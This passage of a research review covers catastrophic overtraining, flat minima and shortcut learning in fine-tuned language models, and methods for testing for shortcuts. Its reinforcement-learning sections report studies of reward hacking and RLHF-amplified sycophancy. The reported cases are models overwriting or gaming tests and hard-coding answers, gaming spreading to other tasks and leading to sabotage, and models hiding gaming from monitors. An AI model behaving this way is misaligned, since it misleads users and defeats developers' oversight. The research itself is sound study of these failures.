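If η*h* is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so training moves away. Training with a learning rate of η therefore can't settle in a minimum sharper than 2/η. This limit is 20 at a rate of 0.1 and 200 at a rate of 0.01, so lowering the rate lets training enter sharper regions. Many networks trained with plain gradient descent end up close to this limit. There is no proof that language models behave the same way, since their optimisers adapt the step size for each parameter.

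Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, first studied the learning rate of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four open models with about a billion parameters each and compared them at equal loss on the fine-tuning data, so that models trained at higher rates wouldn't appear to forget more only because they had learned more. Models fine-tuned at higher rates still did worse on six tests of general ability, which the researchers, like Springer and colleagues, call out-of-distribution. These models' internal representations had also rotated further from where they started.

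In the first hundred steps, this rotation grew roughly in proportion to step size, while the reduction in loss grew less than proportionally. Larger steps therefore caused more rotation for the same reduction in loss. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

Rofin and colleagues then tracked sharpness through the pretraining of five models. Computing it exactly takes too much computation for models this large, so they estimated it by adding a tiny amount of noise to the parameters and measuring how much the next-token predictions changed. For two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and decayed at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number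 of tokens alone caused fragility, it should also have grown throughout the constant phase.

The estimate of sharpness is very close to the noise test that Springer and colleagues used, so the finding that sharper models are more fragile partly restates progressive sensitivity. Rofin and colleagues mainly add the timing. They also tried to test the cause directly by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without a decay, but sharpness did not rise in either run and if anything fell slightly. They suspect the run was too short or the different training text disturbed it, and they acknowledge that they can't claim causation.

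*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence by comparing models pretrained with and without learning rate decay. Without decay, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points lower before fine-tuning than it did with the best decaying schedule, but 1.1 points higher afterwards. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points lower before fine-tuning and 0.3 points higher afterwards. The models without decay were in flatter regions of the loss landscape, and their advantage after fine-tuning also held with pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. These gains are small, and the study varied the schedule rather than the length of training. The results support the idea that decay contributes to the decline in OLMo-1B, but it may not account for all of it.

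### Flatter minima and a gentler transition

If sharpness causes forgetting, pretraining towards flatter regions should reduce it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

Here Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Doubling Δ quadruples the forgetting, and halving κ halves it.

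Their main method, *sharpness-aware minimisation*, minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current parameters. At each step, the program moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Watts and colleagues pretrained a model with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and fine-tuned it on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining, at the same fine-tuning loss. The advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. It remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so the method doesn't work just by slowing training down.

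A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay also helped, and they required less computation. The base model was best when the decay took up 20% of training, but a 5% decay, the shortest tested, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Using the sharpness-aware method only during the decay kept much of its benefit and required about 10% more computation.

The researchers tested this late version by training OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion. The resulting base model scored slightly worse than the standard one on a suite of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions. It showed no improvement on a collection of texts about music. The new model also lost 40% less performance than the standard one when the researchers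 compressed its parameters to 4 bits each.

In their tests, however, the formula usually overestimated the forgetting, and the error grew with longer pretraining. Low curvature therefore seems to limit the damage without predicting its exact size.

Developers can also leave pretraining alone and change how fine-tuning begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B with ordinary fine-tuning, which switches abruptly from the pretraining text to the new data. They then made the switch gradual by minimising

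(1 − α) × (pretraining loss) + α × (fine-tuning loss)

while α rose steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning. With this method, checkpoints from longer pretraining did as well as earlier ones or better, and the best result on one of the two instruction datasets came from the very last checkpoint. Mixing some pretraining text into the whole of fine-tuning also helped. The fragility that Springer and colleagues measured thus depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on the checkpoint. Both remedies require access to suitable pretraining text, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

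### Why long pretraining can still pay

A small model that is somewhat harder to fine-tune may still be the best use of a computing budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* considers models that answer each question several times, where one correct answer is enough. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability

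1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the study's main comparison, the budget for answering allows 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters but only one by a model with 901 million. If the small model is right 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 75% chance of getting at least one of the 27 right. The large model would need to be right 75% of the time to match that.

The researchers fitted their predictions to 106 checkpoints and compared the best small, overtrained models with the best models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks. For example, they scored 49.9% at predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 27.3% for the other models. They also scored higher after fine-tuning on the three tasks with training data, but the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning, as one would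 expect if long pretraining makes fine-tuning harder.

This is compatible with the results from OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues tested whether one model gets worse with more pretraining, while the test-time study compared combinations of model size, training and number of attempts to find the best one for a fixed budget. A small model can be trained past the point where it fine-tunes best and still, with several attempts, beat a larger model that gets only one. But all the models in the test-time study had fewer than a billion parameters, and extra attempts only help if someone can recognise the correct answer among them.

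*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found that later checkpoints of robot control policies succeeded more reliably from easy starting positions but could no longer succeed from some hard ones. Earlier checkpoints did better when the robot had repeated attempts. They also did better after further training than later checkpoints with similar average success. The policies learned from a small set of demonstrations, 200 per task in the main experiments, and later checkpoints increasingly fitted those particular demonstrations. This is closer to ordinary overfitting than to the fragility of a language model.

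### Fragile does not mean reliant on a shortcut

These studies measure forgetting and fragility. They don't measure whether longer pretraining makes a fine-tuned model rely more on surface patterns, because none of their benchmarks varies a shortcut.

Longer pretraining could make a fine-tuned model rely either more or less on shortcuts. If fine-tuning destroys more of what an overtrained model knew, it may destroy the core feature and leave only the easy pattern. But longer pretraining may also make the core feature easier to use. Results on learning rates don't settle the question, because high rates increased forgetting here but reduced reliance on shortcuts in image classifiers.

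A direct experiment would fine-tune checkpoints from different pretraining lengths on the same data, in which a known shortcut usually agrees with the label. It would then test each model on examples where the shortcut and the label disagree. Some of the fine-tuning examples should also contradict the shortcut, because Tu and colleagues found that pretraining protected models mainly by helping them learn from such examples. The researchers would have to compare models at equal fine-tuning loss and include pretraining runs with and without learning-rate decay. They would also need a test without the shortcut, to separate greater reliance on it from a general loss of ability. No published study appears to have done all this with heavily overtrained language models.

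In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied an early version of this question using models pretrained on much less text. They fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was about the surface, such as whether the sentence contains "the", and the other was about grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". They then tested the models on sentences where the rules gave different answers, and repeated the experiment with a few such sentences in the fine-tuning data.

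| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | None on some tasks |

Models pretrained on more text relied less on the surface rule. Most of the models pretrained on less text could learn the grammatical features when no other rule fit the data, so they mainly lacked the tendency to use them. The kind of text also matters. In *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023), models learned to form questions by grammatical structure after pretraining on 5 million words of speech to children, but needed a billion words of Wikipedia to do the same.

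These results may not extend to a model like OLMo-1B, which saw 3 trillion tokens. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested surface patterns at that scale, in models trained on 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of text. But they mostly tested the pretrained models without fine-tuning them, by putting examples in the prompt. In one test, the answers to a series of sums were 1, 2 and 3, and the answer to the next sum was 8, so a model that continued the pattern instead of doing the sum would answer 4.

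Reliance on the pattern fluctuated during pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Comparing one early checkpoint with one late one could therefore give almost any result, so the missing experiment would need several neighbouring checkpoints at each pretraining length.

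Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the checkpoints, from 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model, compared with 21% for the later one. The later checkpoint did worse in both cases, as catastrophic overtraining would predict. But the researchers had picked these two because one did well on their pattern tests and the other badly, so the results are better evidence about the swings between checkpoints than about the effect of longer pretraining.

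## Does reinforcement learning strengthen shortcuts?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples and learns from the ones that score well, whereas in supervised fine-tuning someone chooses the examples in advance. The score is only a proxy for the quality of the work, so anything that raises the score without improving the work can become a shortcut.

For conversation, the score often comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. If people tended to choose the longer, more flattering or more confident answer, the reward model can learn to reward those traits. For programming, the score often comes from running tests on the code. If the model has access to the tests, it can write a program that returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. Researchers call this kind of exploitation *reward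 hacking*.

### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the proxy and the true goal diverge. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then trained a language model to score well with a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

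They measured how far training had moved the language model by its *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of

log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

If every answer the trained model gives has become 20 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is about 3. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

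*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to training time. The table shows an invented case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4.

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
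| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

The gain peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), or about 4.5, and falls back to zero at e^(*a*/*b*), or about 12.2. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy would see steady progress. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, and lowering *b* to 0.3 in this example would move the peak to about 10.3.

Many developers penalize KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The model stopped closer to its starting point, but its true reward at any given distance from that point did not improve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

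Random errors in the proxy alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise that happens to be high, so the true reward rises only half as fast as the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that the decline comes from patterns, such as length, that predict quality among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones. They did not identify which patterns their models had exploited.

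*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Models trained this way relied more on length when they were small or had to stay close to the starting model, which suggests that length is an easy pattern they learn early. Correcting for length did not prevent the later decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole cause.

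How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward among answers and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the useful divergence. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root-of-a-logarithm relationship explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

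### When optimisation increases flattery

Whether more optimisation strengthens a particular shortcut depends on how the reward model scores it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for agreement with a user's mistake. In the ideal case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the trained model gives an answer *y* with a probability proportional to

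π₀(*y*) e^(β*r*(*y*))

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, *r* the reward and β the strength of optimisation. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers agree with the mistake, and the reward model scores them one point higher than corrections. Their share rises to 23% at β = 1, 69% at β = 3 and 94% at β = 5. If they score one point lower instead, their share falls to 4% at β = 1.

Average scores can be misleading under strong optimisation. In another invented case, half the answers initially agree with the mistake and half correct it. Corrections score 1, while one in twenty agreeing answers scores 3 and the rest score 0. The share of agreeing answers falls to 42% at β = 1, then rises to 74% at β = 2, because the exponential gives the rare high scores much more weight. A developer who tested only at β = 1 would conclude that the training reduces sycophancy.

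Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, sycophancy rose with the number of answers written, and on the others it fell. This procedure doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isolates the effect of selecting for the reward.

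### A shortcut that produces its own training data

The share of examples that a shortcut gets right is fixed in a labelled dataset, but in reinforcement learning the training examples change with the model. A shortcut earns no reward if the model never tries it. Once the model tries one and scores well, its next batch of answers uses that shortcut more often, and those answers earn the reward again.

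Many coding experiments use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt pushes the model in proportion to its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If only one of 16 attempts passes the tests, and it does so by gaming them, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If half the attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1, and if all of them pass, the advantage is zero. A rare trick is therefore reinforced most strongly when honest attempts fail. Making more attempts also helps the model find the trick. A trick with a 0.5% chance of appearing in any one attempt has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, and about a 27% chance in 64.

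Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded this process step by step in 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. For each run, they noted the first step at which at least half the attempts gamed the reward. Using more attempts per problem could make this happen earlier. The rate of gaming before training did not determine the timing, and a model that started with a higher rate could take much longer to reach that step. In one environment, the prompt showed some of the tests. Among attempts that passed only those tests, genuine but faulty solutions were fairly common and programs with hard-coded answers much rarer, yet the hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

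Gaming also took over earlier when the easy problems came first than it did in many other orderings, perhaps because this grouped the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions could compete. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of these dynamics from ten runs of a small model and used it to predict runs of a larger one. Its predictions of the typical takeover step were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. The problem orderings they chose using the simulator delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average.

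A pattern rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. As mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the models' answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality before releasing GPT-5.5, but that model still used the words more than its predecessor did.

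### How gaming changes during training

Gaming can fall during training and then return. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that graded their code. In the first ten steps or so, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After that, they mostly rewrote the tests so that any program would pass, and this continued for the rest of training. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. Someone evaluating only a checkpoint from step 20 would have thought the gaming had stopped.

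Wu and Tang think the models returned to gaming because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to gaming, but the other, which solved fewer of them, still went back to it. Both models also went back sooner when Wu and Tang lowered the limit on how many correct solutions could count towards each update. This fits how the advantage is calculated, since a trick gains little over an honest solution that earns the same reward.

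A model's earlier training also affects whether reinforcement learning strengthens shortcuts. *Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, used a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could also pass by changing the problem or the test, and a separate check, not used in training, recorded whether it had really solved the problem. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the number game.

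The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these had passed by gaming it. The fine-tuned models almost never gamed the test at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began to do so within 100 steps. In two of them, the gaming rate peaked at 80–90% while real success declined. In one model of similar size, the gaming rate stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the gamed solutions from the fine-tuning data for one of the two worst-affected models, its gaming rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and real success reached about 78%.

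These runs fit the description of a growing shortcut, because gaming increased while the problems and the scoring rule stayed the same. A general loss of ability can't explain the fall in real success, since the models kept passing the test. Gaming also spread to another set of programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests in that set, 3% gamed them after fine-tuning and 17% did after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to alter the test in the number game, but on these problems they hard-coded answers, so they had generalised beyond a single trick.

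Researchers at Anthropic studied reward gaming in more realistic training environments in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a model that learned to game its rewards in coding environments could become more broadly misaligned, to the point of sabotage in some evaluations. Some countermeasures reduced this effect.

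Thaman compared finished models on multi-step tasks that offered ways to cheat. DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6% of them, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which developers trained from the same pretrained model mainly by reinforcement learning, gamed 13.9%. All of the two models' later training differed, so it isn't certain that reinforcement learning caused the gap, and comparing only finished models doesn't show when the gaming arose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed none of the standard tasks. But models with rates near zero on those tasks gamed harder versions more often, which again suggests that models turn to gaming when honest solutions are difficult. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

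Penalizing gaming can help if the developer can detect it reliably. In the number game, gaming required changing a file, which a simple comparison of files could detect, and real success kept improving under the penalty. Deng and colleagues warn that when a less reliable monitor is part of the reward, the model may learn to hide its gaming from the monitor.

### When longer reinforcement learning helps

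Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on the details of their training data. In the best-known comparison, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They concluded that models trained with supervised fine-tuning tend to memorise their training data and do badly on out-of-distribution examples, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalise better. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), which describes this comparison, also found reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning for legal translation.

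Ren and colleagues dispute the general claim about fine-tuning. They point out that Chu and colleagues did not fine-tune on long worked solutions, and that other comparisons used short training runs or measured what a model forgets rather than what it newly learns. Ren and colleagues took the model from their mathematics experiments and fine-tuned it on worked solutions to the same kind of number game that Khalifa and colleagues used. Its score rose by 13.7 percentage points on mathematics and 6.3 on programming, but fell slightly on following instructions. They did not train a matching model with reinforcement learning, so their results show that fine-tuning can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

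The favourable results for reinforcement learning are compatible with the results on gaming because the rewards differ. Khalifa and colleagues note that in mathematics, a reward for matching the correct final answer nearly coincides with the real goal and leaves little to exploit. With such a reward, more training can keep improving the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The researchers controlled the KL divergence from a reference model, which they periodically reset. The training covered a broad range of tasks, so these gains may come more from practice than from generalisation.

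A model can train for too long even when it is rewarded for real success. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on new computer-security scenarios after every 100 steps of reinforcement learning. With each of four reward designs, success on the new scenarios peaked at 87–90% and then fell while success in training stayed high, the usual sign of overfitting. Two of the designs added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, and agents trained with it often tried familiar methods before they had evidence that these would work. At step 1,000, success was lower with the bonus than without it in both comparisons, at 75% versus 83% in one and 79% versus 87% in the other. Each figure comes from only 100 test runs, so chance could explain either difference alone, but it is less likely to explain both.

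## How should a fine-tuned system be tested for shortcuts?

Suppose a developer tests two fine-tuned models on 1,000 held-out examples, and a shortcut gives the right answer on 950 of them. The first model uses only the shortcut and scores 95%. The second uses only the core feature, which it sometimes misreads, and scores 92%. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would release the model that relies on the shortcut.

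The remaining 50 examples form a small conflict test. The shortcut model gets all of them wrong, while the other model gets about 46 right.

If all errors are equally serious, the shortcut model does better when the shortcut fails in fewer than 8% of users' cases, and worse above that. Developers rarely know this share in advance, so they should report the two scores separately.

Fifty examples are enough to tell 0% from 92%, but few real models are that extreme. An accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent examples has a standard error of

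√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model gets half of 50 conflict cases right (cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers), the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be 40% or 60%. If one model gets 60% of conflict cases right and another 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points with 50 cases per model and 3 points with 500. Testing both models on the same cases usually reduces this error somewhat.

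The formula assumes independent examples, but testers often generate conflict examples from templates. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own evaluation, where the 40 rated outputs per condition came from eight task templates and the error bars don't account for similarity between outputs from the same template. If 50 conflict examples came from ten templates, and results within each template had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 17 independent examples. The standard error at 50% would be 12 points.

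### Conflict examples and examples without the cue

Natural conflict examples are rare when the shortcut is strong, so testers often make their own by editing ordinary ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a *contrastive evaluation*, in which the tester changes one part of an input and measures how the output changes. For example, they used language models to score how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". The difference between the two scores measures how strongly the model associates the profession with a gender. This measures reliance directly and doesn't require a right answer for each example.

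A low score on a conflict test can mean that the model never learned the core feature, or that it learned the feature but the shortcut overrides it. Removing the cue helps distinguish these cases. Park and colleagues laid textures over small photographs and studied linear classifiers trained on raw pixels and on the features of six pretrained networks. They tested the classifiers with the texture removed, and also with the texture present but the object almost entirely obscured. The table shows averages for three of their training conditions.

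| Match rate between texture and object in training | Matching texture: object named | Conflicting texture: object / texture named | Texture removed: object named | Object obscured: texture named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (uninformative) | 57.9% | 56.9% / 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% / 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

The classifiers rank in the opposite order on the ordinary test, shown in the second column, from their order on the conflict test. When the texture was removed, the classifiers from the 75% condition recognised objects almost as well as those trained on uninformative textures. They had learned about the objects, but a conflicting texture often overrode that knowledge. The classifiers from the 100% condition had learned much less about the objects.

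Removing a cue can also make an input unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall partly for that reason. Park and colleagues treat their test as approximate because they had no outlines of the objects and obscured the objects by blurring and fading the whole picture. All these tests cover only the cue that the tester chose to change.

### A control model

A tester also needs a control model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on similar data that lacks the suspected pattern. The secure-code models in the emergent misalignment experiments are an example.

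The best control differs from the tested model in only one respect. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model whose developers published its training data. It often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appeared in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with two numbered parts. When the researchers trained a model on the same examples without the phrase, the model never used it, so the habit came from the fine-tuning data and not from pretraining.

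If retraining is too expensive, a model from another developer can serve as a weaker control. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for answers such as "YES" or "No". The new wording didn't ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results for Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained on that data, hardly changed. If the new wording had simply made the questions harder, Qwen2-7B should have done worse too. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is less direct than a comparison with a retrained copy.

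A control can fail less obviously if its harmless training data has shorter answers or simpler vocabulary than the data under test, because the comparison then includes the effect of those differences. A control can show that the data caused a behaviour, but it can show which pattern in the data was responsible only if nothing else changed.

### Several seeds

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. To test for this, they pretrained BERT with five different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, with 20 different seeds, which gave 100 models. Accuracy on one standard test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. Accuracy on HANS, where word overlap is misleading, varied far more and was almost uncorrelated with standard accuracy (a rank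 correlation of 0.07).

The models' associations between gender and profession varied widely too. All 100 models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from the pretraining seed, which a developer who downloads a pretrained model can't change.

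Copies of the same image network also differed more on unfamiliar images than on the standard test. Fifty copies of a standard network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease showed the same pattern when tested on images from a type of camera they hadn't trained on.

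Accuracy on small groups of test examples also varies between seeds by chance. To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the group labels and measured how much the accuracies of ten skin-disease classifiers then varied. For one skin type with 437 pictures, the real variation was no larger than chance would often produce (*p* = 0.29). For another with 798 pictures, the variation was probably larger than chance would explain (*p* = 0.03), though they call the analysis exploratory.

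The spread between seeds can help a developer decide what to change. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut improves held-out accuracy. For instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous, so a classifier that uses the marks makes better predictions on such pictures. The shortcut also does better in the example of the 1,000 test items, where it scores 95% and the core feature scores 92%. In such cases most seeds will probably adopt the shortcut, and the developer has to change the data or the objective. If only some seeds adopt it, the developer may be able to keep a better one.

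Testing only a few seeds can easily miss a problem. If one training run in five produces a model that relies heavily on a shortcut, five runs have a 33% chance of producing no such model, and ten runs have an 11% chance. Good results from several seeds also don't guarantee a good result from the next, so the developer still has to test the exact model that users will get.

### Choosing a checkpoint

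Testing should cover a series of checkpoints and continue after the task score levels off, because broad misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared only after the model had learned most of its task. A warning signal like Monin's could help testers decide where to test more checkpoints, but it raises too many false alarms to replace the tests.

If a developer scores every checkpoint and reports the highest score, that score tends to overstate the checkpoint's accuracy because it is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each on 500 examples. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 73%. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints mostly miss the same questions.

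Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 completed fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics. The median difference between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points. They chose the checkpoint that did best on one half of the test questions and compared it with the run's last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the questions used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

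Chang and colleagues then used separate questions to choose a checkpoint and to test it in 60 of the mathematics runs. Choosing with about 310 questions instead of 32 raised the final accuracy by 0.32 points. Choosing by accuracy was 0.71 points better than choosing by the lowest validation loss, but only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Twelve new runs on common-sense questions gave a similar result, even with 1,024 questions for choosing the checkpoint. They regard the comparison with the last checkpoint as unresolved, since there could be a small benefit.

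They measured ordinary accuracy, so their results don't rule out that choosing a checkpoint can reduce reliance on a shortcut. The differences between checkpoints may be much larger on a test for the shortcut, as they were in Monin's networks. But conflict tests are usually small, which makes the choice noisier. If 50 conflict examples are split evenly between choosing the checkpoint and the final test, accuracy on each set of 25 has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

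Splitting the examples at random may not be enough. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that measures how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, lists ways in which test information can reach a model. Samples from a common source can end up on both sides of the split, test examples can be near-copies of training examples, and developers can query the same held-out set repeatedly. If the conflict examples come from templates, all examples from the same template should therefore go on the same side of the split. If a developer changes the training after a poor result on the final test, the next final test needs new examples, because the old ones have already influenced the developer's choices.

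### Looking for cues nobody suspected

All the tests so far require someone to suspect a particular cue in advance. Language and formatting are sensible places to start, since models strongly favored them over features such as lying or harmfulness in the experiments that set text features against each other. But a developer can't list every accidental pattern in a large training set.

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model also learns accidental differences between them. If most of the formal language occurs in the programming exercises, for example, the model can learn to respond to formal language by writing code. Murray and colleagues call this problem *chunky post-training*, and they built one tool to search for such failures and another to trace them back to the data.

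The search tool, SURF, needs only a description of an unwanted behaviour and the ability to send prompts to the model. It works with short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model typically writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five of these attributes. Another language model scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is a clear failure. SURF stores the prompts with the highest scores and draws attributes for the next round in proportion to

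the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that contain the attribute

An attribute that occurs in two stored prompts with scores of 90 and 80 has a weight of 170, so SURF draws it about four times as often as one that occurs only in a prompt with a score of 40. Each search usually takes 5 to 15 rounds to settle, and about 15 searches run in parallel, so one investigation can involve tens of thousands of prompts.

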